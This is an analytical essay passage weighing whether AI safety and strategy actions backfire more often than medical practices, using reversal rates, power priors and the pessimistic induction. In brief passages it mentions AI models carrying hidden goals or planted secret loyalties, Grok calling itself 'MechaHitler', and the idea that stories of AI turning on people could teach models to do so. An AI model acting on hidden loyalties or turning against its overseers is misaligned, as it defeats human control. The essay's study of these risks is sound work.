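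The term "outside view" had become a problem by 2021, when the Center on Long-Term Risk published Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"*. Kokotajlo had heard people use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for bias and dismissing ideas that sound weird, and guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The evidence for reference classes doesn't automatically support the other methods. For example, someone who says "people overrate their plans, so I'll double my estimate that this one backfires" has picked the factor of two by intuition. Kokotajlo wanted to keep all these methods, including reference classes, but call each by its own name. A defender of the old term can answer that it still usefully distinguishes looking for patterns in past cases from reasoning about how something works.

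Kokotajlo's list of substitutes includes "analogy", for a comparison with fewer cases or looser similarities than a reference class should have. The medical argument has plenty of cases, but they are only loosely similar to AI strategy judgments, so it is probably an analogy, even though it gives a precise number.

### What a fair class requires

Statisticians have a stricter version of the barrel test. Cases are exchangeable when, before seeing outcomes, nothing known makes one likelier than another to go wrong. For two cases, this means

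Pr(first wrong, second right) = Pr(first right, second wrong)

and for a larger number, the probability depends only on how many go wrong and not on which ones. Exchangeability concerns what the observer knows, so cases can be exchangeable for a layperson and not for a specialist.

An imagined bet can test whether someone regards two cases as exchangeable. Suppose they learn that exactly one of two measures, compression stockings for stroke patients or restrictions on chip exports, did more harm than good. If they would rather bet on one than the other as the harmful measure, they don't regard the two as exchangeable. Most people would have a preference, if only because a government that loses access to chips will look for ways around the restriction, while blood clots don't adapt to treatment in this way.

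The argument about AI strategy requires less than this, because its conclusion is only that AI strategy judgments are wrong at least as often as judgments tested in trials. It would be enough if every known difference made AI strategy more error-prone. The trial reversal rate would then be a minimum for the error rate in AI strategy.

In a fair reference class, a similar process produces the outcomes. This may be a separate requirement from exchangeability or a reason to expect it. Trials and AI strategy seem to differ in what happens after the action. Doctors give a drug to thousands of separate patients, and the trial ends within a few years, whereas an AI strategy is carried out once and changes the behaviour of everyone who hears of it. The comparison looks better if the relevant process is how people arrive at mistaken beliefs. If plausible stories and expert agreement mislead people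 in both fields, the difference in subject may matter less than it seems.

The medical counts provide a partial check on that idea. Among tests of established practices, nearly the same method gave a reversal rate of 13% in cancer medicine and 24% in the three general journals. Cancer doctors presumably reason much like other doctors, so the field, or how its trials get published, seems to make a large difference. If the rate can nearly double within medicine, it could easily differ more between medicine and AI policy.

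Cases must also enter the two classes in similar ways. A practice appears in the medical counts if doctors had adopted it, a trial was possible, someone funded one and a leading journal published the result. AI strategy judgments would come from essays, company announcements and policy debates, where people mostly discuss the important and controversial ones. It also isn't clear how to count these judgments, so the analyst would have to make up the total used to calculate a rate. Founding a company could be one judgment or a dozen, with separate ones about whom to hire, what to publish and when to release a product.

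### Discounting borrowed data

A class that isn't quite fair may still contain some information. Statisticians who design drug trials regularly face this situation when an older trial studied similar patients but not the same ones. Using the older trial's data is called "borrowing," and a January 2026 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, includes it among its examples. Ji (2026) stresses in a commentary on the draft, *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, that companies must justify their starting assumptions, especially when they borrow outside data.

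One standard tool is the power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000. It turns old data into a starting belief about a new situation, but lets the analyst reduce their influence with a weight a between 0 and 1. If θ is the unknown rate, then

belief about θ ∝ (probability of the old data given θ)ᵃ × initial belief about θ

The old data count in full when the weight a is 1 and not at all when it is 0. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains that applying this weight to an older study of n patients is like adding a × n patients.

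The reversal data fit this formula easily. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found 396 reversals among 1,644 tests of established practice, which leaves 1,248 tests that were not reversals. For a given rate θ, the probability of such a record is proportional to θ³⁹⁶(1 − θ)¹²⁴⁸. Raising this to the power a multiplies both exponents by a. If the initial belief treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the result is a beta distribution, a standard curve for beliefs about a proportion:

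θ ~ Beta(1 + 396a, 1 + 1248a)

with a mean of (1 + 396a) / (2 + 1644a). *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* uses the same form for trials that can't recruit enough children, and varies the weight to see how much the answer depends on it.

For the AI strategy example, we have to treat every reversal as a sign reversal, meaning that the practice did harm on balance. In most of them, though, the practice only failed to show a benefit, so the percentages below illustrate the method and don't estimate how often AI strategies backfire. The standard deviation measures how widely the belief is spread around its mean.

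| Weight a | Trials' worth of evidence | Mean rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,644 | 24% | 1 point |
| 0.1 | 164 | 24% | 3 points |
| 0.01 | 16 | 27% | 10 points |
| 0.001 | 1.6 | 38% | 23 points |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 29 points |

The estimate of the rate looks almost certain at full weight, but at a thousandth the rate could be nearly anything. The mean rises as the weight falls because the initial belief, which has a mean of 50%, has more influence when the data count for less. The rise doesn't show that AI is riskier than medicine. Starting instead from Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%, gives 24% at full weight and 12% at a thousandth. Once the weight is small, whether the estimate is 12% or 38% depends almost entirely on what the analyst believed before looking at any trials.

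Counting only harmful reversals changes the estimate far more when the trials get full weight than when they are heavily discounted. A rough guess from the published examples is that about 80 of the 396 reversals did harm. With that count, the flat starting belief leads to a mean of 5% at full weight and 30% at a thousandth of full weight. Someone who thinks medicine has very little to do with AI strategy therefore gains almost nothing by classifying the trials more carefully.

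In medicine, the data can sometimes determine the weight, because results from the new trial arrive and statisticians can compare them with the old ones. Even then, the methods are strongly biased towards discounting the old data. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and Held, 2022) examines what happens when analysts treat the weight as unknown and estimate it. As both data sets grow, the estimated weight can fall to 0 if they conflict, but it never reaches 1, even if they agree perfectly. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen and colleagues, 2023) proves for a broad family of models that any discrepancy eventually drives the weight to 0. It also proposes ways of choosing the initial belief about the weight so that analysts borrow more when the data sets agree and less when they conflict.

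AI strategy has no new results to compare, so whoever sets the weight is relying on judgment alone. The medical counts do suggest a rough upper limit. Suppose someone had used the 24% rate to predict the 40% rate in the 2013 study of the New England Journal of Medicine. At full weight, the prediction would have been off by about fifteen standard deviations. At a weight of 0.1 it would still have been off by almost five, and the gap shrinks to two only at a weight of about 0.02, where 1,644 trials count as about 33. Some of the gap is due to different definitions, but both sets were medical trials, and it's hard to see why AI strategy should get a higher weight than that.

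## The case that AI strategy goes wrong more often

Several differences between medicine and AI strategy seem to make AI strategy more error-prone, most obviously its lack of feedback.

### Expertise without feedback

The psychologist Gary Klein has spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition works. Fire commanders, for example, usually think of a single plan, run through it in their heads and carry it out if they see no problem. They can do this because they have seen enough fires to recognize what is happening. Kahneman, by contrast, assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army early in his career and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as sure.

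Kahneman and Klein (2009) expected to disagree when they began comparing their views, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses who care for sick newborns meet both. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how.

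Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Philip Tetlock's 2005 study found that highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible, and ask how the 20th century would have gone if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

Shanteau (1992) also argued in *Competence in experts* that competence depends partly on the task. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. According to Kahneman and Klein, the favourable conditions on his list include predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback and a subject that doesn't keep changing. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that feedback should be immediate. AI strategy does badly on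 all of these. A founder may start only one AI company, in an industry that changes every few months, and the outcome that matters could be decades away.

The feedback that AI strategists do get may mislead them. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) describes "hidden failure", in which a project attracts users, citations and funding but doesn't reduce the risk, or even increases it. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early 20th century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. Someone who founds an AI company because a race seems inevitable could similarly help cause the race, then take it as confirmation that they were right.

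But doctors also have trouble learning from experience, because they can't see what would have happened to a patient without the treatment. Physicians appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are good at some of their tasks and bad at others. The medical reversal rates therefore already include mistakes that everyday practice had failed to correct. Without trials, mistakes about AI will last longer, but that doesn't necessarily make a first guess about a company less accurate than one about a drug.

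Kahneman and Klein were also writing about intuition, whereas people often present their views on AI strategy as long written arguments, which others can check step by step. Expertise may cover part of a judgment. A specialist can know which chipmaking machines China can't replace, but have no special ability to tell whether withholding them makes the world safer. A lack of feedback is a good reason to expect guesswork on that second question, but not to expect answers that are worse than guesses.

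### Goals that conflict

Some actions have uncertain effects because they reduce one danger and increase another. In November 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member then running the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, discussed the main example with 80,000 Hours. People who fear that humans will lose control of AI often want only a few companies to develop it, because two companies can coordinate more easily than ten and are easier for a regulator to watch. But if this works, a very small number of people end up with an extremely powerful technology, and Toner thinks such concentrations of power have usually turned out badly for everyone else.

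Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Toner, added that, conversely, obvious ways to prevent a concentration of power can make it harder to keep AI under control. Applying the point to chips, he said that other countries are vulnerable to exploitation if nearly all the world's computing power is in the United States. Toner thought this was probably right, although she hadn't considered it much.

Whether such a measure helps on balance depends on how likely each danger is. Wiblin notes that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2. Suppose a measure removes a tenth of that risk but adds one percentage point to the chance of an equally bad concentration of power. At a risk of 1 in 2, it removes five points and adds one, so it is clearly worthwhile. At 1 in 1,000, it removes a hundredth of a point and adds one, so it is clearly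 harmful. The measure breaks even at a risk of 10%, which is well inside the range of disagreement.

Some measures avoid this trade-off. Toner recommends that AI companies disclose more, that governments hire more technical staff, and that researchers learn more about how AI systems work. She also wants better defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Wiblin's example is a method for finding hidden goals in an AI model. It could expose a goal that arose by accident during training, or a secret loyalty that somebody had planted in order to seize power.

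Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, is less confident that technical work can avoid the problem. He discussed this in October 2025 in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems behave as people intend. It might draw researchers towards a method that fails when another would have worked, or convince companies they have solved a problem when they haven't. Its results also influence policy, and most AI policy either centralizes power or spreads it out. Karnofsky thinks anything with such an effect has close to a 50% chance of being harmful.

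That seems too pessimistic for some of Toner's proposals, such as defences against biological attack, which would be useful whoever controlled AI. But when a measure involves a trade-off, its benefit is smaller than it looks to someone who worries about only one of the dangers.

### Opponents who react

People who work in global health may argue about priorities, but they mostly agree that fewer children should die of preventable diseases, and hardly anyone campaigns against that goal. In AI, Karnofsky says, some coalition wants the opposite of almost anything a person might try to achieve, which makes it easy to turn people into opponents. He has heard many stories of people who did great safety work but badly annoyed one particular person. A campaign to alarm the public could antagonize far more people.

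A reaction makes a beneficial action harmful on net, though, only if it outweighs the action's benefits and would not have happened anyway. Toner makes the second point about export controls. By 2015 at the latest, China's government assumed that the US would try to cut off its technology supplies, and American measures against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei then seemed to confirm this. She doubts that the later controls on chipmaking equipment changed China's attitude much further. The controls on the chips themselves are harder to judge, but she recalls that China didn't retaliate much at first. Her centre's research supported the equipment controls, so she isn't a neutral witness, but the early dates suggest that China would have built up its own chip industry anyway.

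Karnofsky similarly argues that most AI companies wouldn't slow down even if the others did. If everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous left the industry, he expects progress would slow only slightly, and mainly because fewer people would be working on it. If he is right, one more safety-minded company shouldn't make its rivals hurry much either. Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, so he has a large financial stake in the answer. A critic could reply that rivals who want to win will react more strongly to a new competitor than rivals who would prefer to slow down.

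### Karnofsky's odds

Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether someone could think a well-defined AI safety project was at least 60% likely to do good, and at most 40% likely to be neutral or harmful, or whether the odds were closer to 51/49. Karnofsky replied that 60/40 may be reasonable for work with a small scope. But most people who go into AI hope to improve humanity's long-run future, and for an impact of that size he thought the odds were "worse than 51/49", or "50+ε%", which means only just above even. He still considers AI safety a great cause to work in.

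*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* paraphrases this as a 49% chance that Karnofsky's actions are making things worse. That is roughly what he said, but the 40% and 49% in Wiblin's question included projects that make no difference. Wiblin thought it overwhelmingly likely that almost any piece of AI safety work won't matter in the end.

The odds also depend on how far ahead one looks. Karnofsky judged actions by their effects on everyone who will ever live, and he said that malaria nets would be very close to 50/50 by that standard too. He called this a bigger issue than the opposition between coalitions. Medical trials mostly measure what happens to patients within a few years, so comparing their results with Karnofsky's odds would make AI strategy look worse simply because the standard is harder. Wiblin thought that work on alignment and security was closer to 60/40 when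 looking 20 to 50 years ahead.

### How far uncertainty can raise the rate

A simple model shows how odds like these arise. Suppose that the effects of some class of actions are normally distributed, which means that they follow a bell curve, with mean m and a spread, or standard deviation, of s. The share of actions with a negative effect is then

share negative = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x. If the average action does 0.1 units of good, the share that does harm depends on the spread as follows.

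| Spread s | m/s | Share negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 49.6% |

As the spread grows, the share of harmful actions approaches 50% but never passes it, because −m/s stays below zero as long as the average effect is positive. All the arguments so far are reasons to expect a share closer to 50%. Conflicting goals make m smaller, unpredictable reactions make s larger, and a lack of feedback keeps people from learning to pick better actions, which would raise m. Even if nobody had any skill, m would be zero and only half of the actions would do harm.

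That would still be much worse than the 8 to 22% for medical interventions, a range that probably overstates how often they do harm on balance. So one can argue from uncertainty alone that AI strategy judgments have the wrong sign more often than medical ones, but that argument can't show that most AI strategy judgments have the wrong sign.

In this model, 60/40 odds mean that the average benefit is about a quarter of the spread, and 51/49 odds mean about a fortieth. Even a small advantage can add up over many projects. Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that doubling all the work on AI safety would surely be better than a 51/49 bet. Karnofsky agreed that it probably would, since random errors tend to cancel out in a larger sample. For n independent projects, the chance that their combined effect is positive is Φ(√n × m/s). If each has a 51% chance of helping, a hundred of them have a 60% chance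 of helping overall, and ten thousand have a 99% chance.

The projects have to be independent, but people who work on AI safety read the same essays and share many assumptions. If the effects of any two projects had a correlation of just 0.01, the chance of an overall benefit would not rise much above 60%, however many projects there were. For example, if it is a mistake to think that fewer AI companies would be safer, a thousand projects based on that belief will mostly repeat the mistake.

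The bell curve leaves out actions that make no difference. If nine actions in ten have no effect and 46% of the rest do harm, then fewer than 5% of all actions do harm. The curve is also symmetrical, and real effects may not be. If six actions in ten each do 1 unit of harm and the other four each do 3 units of good, most actions do harm even though the average effect is a gain of 0.6 units. But this requires a lopsided distribution of effects, and more uncertainty alone wouldn't produce it.

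If effects are roughly symmetrical, most actions in a class can be harmful only if their average effect, m, is negative. For example, 69% are harmful when m is −0.1 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.2. For m to be negative, there would have to be some reason why actions that look safe tend to make things worse.

### When safety work is the danger

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, proposes one such reason. Company leaders and policymakers can recognize some safety problems, such as a chatbot that will help to build a biological weapon, and are unlikely to allow the release of a system while such a problem seems unsolved. But they may well allow the release of a system with an obscure problem that they don't understand or haven't noticed. If they would have waited until the recognizable problem was solved, solving it sooner mostly brings the release forward,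 which leaves researchers less time to work on the obscure problems.

Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each year of solving an obscure problem. If leaders release the system after ten years, the chance that the problem is still unsolved is 60%. If quick progress on the visible problems brings the release forward to eight years, the chance rises to 66%. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may have low or even negative expected value, and that making an obscure problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

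The argument fails if leaders are willing to release AI systems with obvious faults, because fixing those faults then just makes the systems safer. A commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Wei Dai replied that the argument would then apply to whichever problems do delay a release. That is fair, but there may not be many such problems.

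Wei Dai also discusses a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that work on visible problems may be a necessary step towards solving obscure ones. For example, researchers who train today's chatbots using people's ratings of their answers may learn things they will need for controlling far more capable systems. Wei Dai responds that some problems are even more obscure, and that working on those might be safer and more valuable. Both could be right about different projects, so it would be hard to say whether work on visible problems does harm on average without looking at each project.

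Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Safety* from the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her. Their argument about AI has four premises.

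1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen. Their suggested threshold is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

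It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures, but this conclusion depends mostly on the first premise. If a failure now would do 10 units of harm and a later one would do 100, a measure that only postpones the failure adds 90 units of harm. If the measure might also prevent failure altogether, then in this example it is worth adopting if it brings the chance of a later failure below 10%.

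Cappelen and colleagues argue against the optimistic view that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Safety, they say, depends on fallible people and equipment and gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. AI could help develop better safeguards, but if its ability to do harm ever got ahead of them, even temporarily, the results would be worse the later this happened. These are good reasons to doubt that safeguards will ever be perfect, but they don't make failure certain, and without that certainty the argument depends on numbers that nobody has.

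Another reply is that the first failure isn't the only one that matters. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that AI is similar, because losing the village might have prompted precautions that saved the town. They also suggest that AI that seems safe would attract more funding and so bring the final catastrophe closer. But they concede that such cases need careful weighing as a whole, which is a much weaker conclusion than their original one.

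They also concede that some measures could limit the damage. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall, so she might come to less harm even though she fell from a greater height. A safety measure that both prevents accidents and contains them could work in the same way, and the argument doesn't rule this out.

Even if both arguments are sound, they apply only to some kinds of action. Both count against a safety-minded AI company that solves visible problems while building more powerful systems. Restricting chips is more like keeping the climber near the ground, and Cappelen and colleagues mention limits on hardware as one policy that might follow from their argument. Raising public alarm could also be good by Wei Dai's standard if it drew attention to problems that leaders had missed. So the mechanisms that could push the share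 of harmful actions above one half for AI companies would, if anything, lower it for chip restrictions and public alarm.

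## Inferring future reversals from past ones in AI safety

Someone who doubts that medicine resembles AI strategy can instead look at whether past beliefs in AI safety have held up. People have been trying to make advanced AI safer for more than two decades, and some of them now have doubts about things that once seemed plainly helpful. If that has happened often, people may come to doubt today's beliefs too.

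### The argument from past surprises

Philosophers call this a pessimistic induction: people had to give up many past beliefs of some kind, so they will probably have to give up many present ones too. Anthony DiGiovanni applied it to large-scale altruism in a 2025 essay series, which *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) summarizes. DiGiovanni argues that effective altruists have repeatedly found considerations that changed whether a project seemed good or harmful, so there are probably more that nobody has found yet. Some of those would presumably do the same for what people are doing now. DiGiovanni uses this as one step towards a more radical conclusion, that unawareness leaves nobody able to rank such actions at all, but the induction can be judged separately.

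The same reasoning supports trust in everyday decisions, because people have solved many small practical problems and the surprises were mostly minor. DiGiovanni thinks attempts to improve the whole future have no such record of success.

His examples include technological progress, which seems to have been good for people throughout history but looks bad if its main effect now is to speed up AI and leave less time to make it safe. Some economists have since argued that faster progress could reduce the danger. Another example is helping the United States beat China to advanced AI. Its supporters knew this could make the race worse, but more recently some have also begun to doubt that an American project would be much better than a Chinese one.

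DiGiovanni also argues that a discovery can change a project's sign just by shrinking its estimated benefits. Suppose a project is expected to do 10 units of good but takes people away from another that would have done 8, for a net gain of 2. If the project turns out to do only 5 units of good, the result is a net loss of 3, even though it still helps the people it was meant to help. GiveWell's corrections to the deworming estimate did not change its sign, but a correction that large could easily have reversed a choice between deworming and something else.

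Medical reversals come from trials, but the reversals in DiGiovanni's AI examples came from new arguments that people found convincing. The new AI views may be no more accurate than the old ones.

A series of flips also doesn't make today's verdict more likely wrong than right. Suppose each new consideration has a probability p of flipping the apparent sign, independently of the others, and that the view people end up with is correct. Today's verdict is then right if the number of flips is even, which after n considerations has the probability

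½ × (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ)

If each new consideration has a 20% chance of reversing the verdict (p = 20%), today's verdict has an 80% chance of being right with one more consideration to come, 54% with five, and just over 50% with ten. The induction can therefore lower confidence in a judgment to about 50%, but it can't show that most actions backfire.

In the usual historical illustration, philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, living in the Middle Ages. They would probably not have thought of the benefits of science, or of how much good they could do by bringing the scientific and industrial revolutions forward. They might instead have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence. Greaves and MacAskill raise the case as a challenge to their own longtermism, and reply that a decision can be reasonable given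 what people know at the time. This defends the decision makers but doesn't improve the results of their decisions.

The example is imaginary, and it is hard to say how much a medieval campaign of this kind would have changed the present. In *AMA: Anthony DiGiovanni*, a question-and-answer thread from July 2026, the participant mal_graham suggested a real one. Alchemists looking for eternal life discovered gunpowder, and they could hardly have imagined modern warfare. But as mal_graham also says, somebody would eventually have discovered it anyway, so the alchemists only caused the harm of having it earlier. The same difficulty arises with the main example from AI.

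### Early warnings and the AI companies

In the 2000s, a few writers began to warn that machines much smarter than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Warning people was riskier than it seems, because an argument that AI could end humanity is also an argument that AI could become enormously powerful, and some of those who listened wanted to build it.

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* says that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites no evidence for this, but there is some. In a Twitter post in February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI safety, had got many people interested in human-level AI, helped DeepMind to get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is Altman's own recollection,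 and he was partly teasing a critic. The connection is hardly in doubt for Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI and have said that they wanted to put more weight on safety.

It is reasonably well established that the warnings influenced some founders, but their overall effect has to be inferred. Other people might have started similar companies at about the same time, since universities and Google were already making rapid progress with neural networks. The three companies might have sped up AI by less than it seems, because they competed for many of the same researchers. Even if the companies sped it up a great deal, the warnings also led most of the people who now work on AI safety into the field, including some who work at those same companies.

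The effect of the warnings depends heavily on what would have happened without them. If they brought powerful AI forward by three years but serious safety research forward by ten, safety researchers will have had seven more years of work by the time powerful AI arrives. If they brought safety research forward by only two years, researchers will have had one year less. Nobody knows either number. DiGiovanni suspects that the downside could easily be larger, because progress may be harder on safety than on capabilities, and more people want to work on capabilities. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns how fast the two kinds of research progress and doesn't show how much the warnings changed either one.

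People who take the backfire seriously disagree about its size. *A brief list* puts the chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far at perhaps 60%, and describes the estimate as very easy to shift. DiGiovanni also mentions that stories about AI turning on people have ended up in the text AI systems learn from, and might teach them to behave that way. According to *A brief list*, this probably doesn't matter much, because the stories are a small part of the training text and developers do a lot of further training afterwards.

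Training models on people's ratings of their answers is a similar case. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get AI to do what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful and so easier to sell. Some people therefore worried that it was speeding up AI, and *A brief list* notes that they now say the same about research into how models work inside and tests of what models can do. Again, a company with a chatbot to sell would have looked for a way to make it follow instructions even if safety researchers hadn't found one first.

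### Surprise or misjudgment

DiGiovanni has invited criticism of the wider argument. A competition for critiques attracted 76 essays. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, awarded several smaller prizes but not the top prize of up to $50,000 (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Ben West raised some of the most pointed objections to the induction itself in the July thread.

West asked for the clearest example of a flip. In a clear example, people would have had a narrow range of estimates centred on a benefit before the discovery, and a narrow range centred on a harm afterwards. The examples West knew, such as someone saving the life of the young Hitler, were bad luck that nobody could have foreseen. West didn't count early warnings about AI, guessing that most of the people who gave them already thought they might be doing harm.

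DiGiovanni replied that this standard is too strict. If people judged something good on balance, however uncertainly, and a new consideration then made them judge it bad on balance, their first verdict wasn't robust. He added that clear reversals are rare in work on the far future because the people doing it are usually very uncertain already.

That is reasonable up to a point, but it makes flips easy. Someone who thinks a project has a 51% chance of doing good needs only a slight nudge to think the chance is 49%. Karnofsky puts much AI work close to those odds, so people could change their minds about it every few months without learning much. If such changes counted, the number of flips would mainly reflect how close people's estimates were to 50% to begin with.

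The clearest example of a reversal DiGiovanni could offer comes from animal welfare. Many people persuaded to eat less beef will eat chicken instead, and it takes a hundred or more chickens to provide as much meat as one cow. He guessed that many people who care about animals once thought discouraging beef was clearly good and now think it is clearly bad. But researchers can check what people eat when they give up beef, and AI strategy lacks that kind of feedback.

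West replied that even this wasn't a new discovery, and recalled probably reading about it in a 2007 post by Brian Tomasik. The concern about drawing attention to AI was old too. Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011, and West remembered someone at a 2015 conference saying that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was doing net harm for this reason. On West's account, people knew about the risk but misjudged its size.

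DiGiovanni answered that many of these were cases of "coarse awareness". People knew in a general way that warnings could backfire, but they hadn't pictured the specific chain of events, and arguably that is why they gave the risk too little weight. This answer has some merit, since someone who agreed that "publicity might attract the wrong people" and then forgot about it might have changed their plans if they had pictured a reader of their essay raising a billion dollars to build the technology it warned about. But almost any misjudgment can be redescribed in this way, because nobody pictures a risk in full detail, so counting every such case will produce many examples in any field.

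A judgment with the wrong sign counts as an error whether the people who made it missed a risk or underrated it, so this disagreement doesn't matter much for the error rate. It matters more for what to do next. People who underrate known risks can try to weigh them better, for instance by asking someone hostile to the plan to estimate them, but they can't weigh a consideration nobody has thought of.

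West's other objection was that big surprises seem to have stopped coming. Effective altruists used to talk a great deal about finding crucial considerations that would change everything, and then mostly stopped. Their conference discussions now seemed to West like more precise versions of those in 2016. *A brief list* offers some support, since it says that people already knew about every risk on it several years ago, though it also says they are unlikely to know about every risk there is. West acknowledged that the lull could mean that effective altruists are bad at this kind of research, or that the next big surprise hasn't arrived yet.

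Ten years without a sign-flipping consideration is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If a field came across one per decade on average, at random times, it would still have a 37% chance of going ten years without one. At one every five years, the chance would be 14%. A ten-year gap therefore makes it less likely that such considerations are frequent, but a few more could still emerge before anyone knows how AI turns out.

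### The same argument about science

Philosophers of science have been arguing about an older pessimistic induction for more than a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that some of what passed for science in his day would come to look like the scholasticism of the Middle Ages. Two years later, the physiologist Charles Richet used the same history to argue for optimism. Two chemists had declared in 1823 that the colouring matter of blood would almost certainly never be found, but within forty years other scientists had isolated and studied it. Richet concluded from cases like this that it is unreasonable to claim that any scientific question will never be answered.

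The modern version comes from Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), which argues against scientific realists, who hold that a theory that predicts and explains a great deal is probably at least roughly true. Laudan pointed to successful theories about things that don't exist, such as the aether that was supposed to carry light. He thought that for every successful theory whose basic entities we still believe in, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose entities we don't. If that ratio holds today, a successful theory has a one in seven chance of being true.

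Peter Lewis objected in 2001 that this is a fallacy, and Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, explain the mistake with a medical test. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test detects every case but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, and only 1 of them will be ill. Even though the test is good, a positive result is usually wrong because the disease is rare. The base rate fallacy is interpreting a test result without considering how common the condition is.

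In the same way, success can be a good test of truth even if most successful past theories were false. In the made-up numbers below, every true theory and 5% of false ones succeed, both in the past and now.

| | Past | Present |
|---|---|---|
| True theories | 10 | 500 |
| False theories | 1,200 | 500 |
| Successful and true | 10 | 500 |
| Successful but false | 60 | 25 |
| Share of successful theories that are false | 86% | 5% |

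The past column gives Laudan's ratio of six to one. But if a scientist today believes a successful theory, they will be right 95% of the time, because there are now far more true theories to begin with.

In AI strategy, the counterpart of a true theory is an idea that does more good than harm, and the counterpart of a successful theory is an idea that survives careful argument. The share of surviving ideas that are wrong depends on both how many of the original ideas were good and how well people argue. If early safety advocates had mostly bad ideas to choose from and today's advocates have better ones, a poor past record is weak evidence about the present. But if good ideas have become scarcer, because the situation is less familiar or the easy things are done, the present error rate could be higher than the past one. Magnus and Callender compare the induction from past to present to pouring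 half the balls from an urn into a second urn and drawing only from the second. The draws reveal what remains in the first urn only if both urns have the same mixture, and people disagree about whether past and present ideas do. If we could establish the share of good ideas today, we wouldn't need the induction.

Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, defends Laudan. On Saatsi's reading, Laudan was attacking the realists' reason for believing current theories, not predicting how many of them will fail. A long list of successful but false theories weakens that reason even if every current theory is true. Saatsi also objects that Lewis's reply depends on many past theories having been both false and unsuccessful, and nobody can say which theories to count. The count might include only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything ever published in a journal.

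DiGiovanni's induction seems stronger when read in Saatsi's way. A few good examples of people who felt sure they were helping, and probably weren't, are enough to show that feeling sure is weak evidence that you are helping. That should lower anyone's confidence in an AI strategy judgment that rests on intuition. But the claim that AI strategy is wrong "at least as often" as medicine requires an error rate, which a few examples can't establish.

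Saatsi discusses another fallacy, which Marc Lange described in 2002. Suppose a company's board has ten members and has had 240 replacements in ten years. A new member might expect most of the board to be gone soon, but perhaps nine of the ten have been there all along and a single seat has changed hands 240 times. Saatsi denies that Laudan made this mistake, because Laudan's conclusion isn't about what will happen next. DiGiovanni's conclusion is at least partly about that, and his AI examples cluster, with several about whether it is good to speed up AI or to help one country get there first. People may keep changing their minds about those questions for years while their views on, say, defending AI companies against hackers stay much the same. If so, a total count of reversals would overstate the doubt about security work and understate the doubt about racing.

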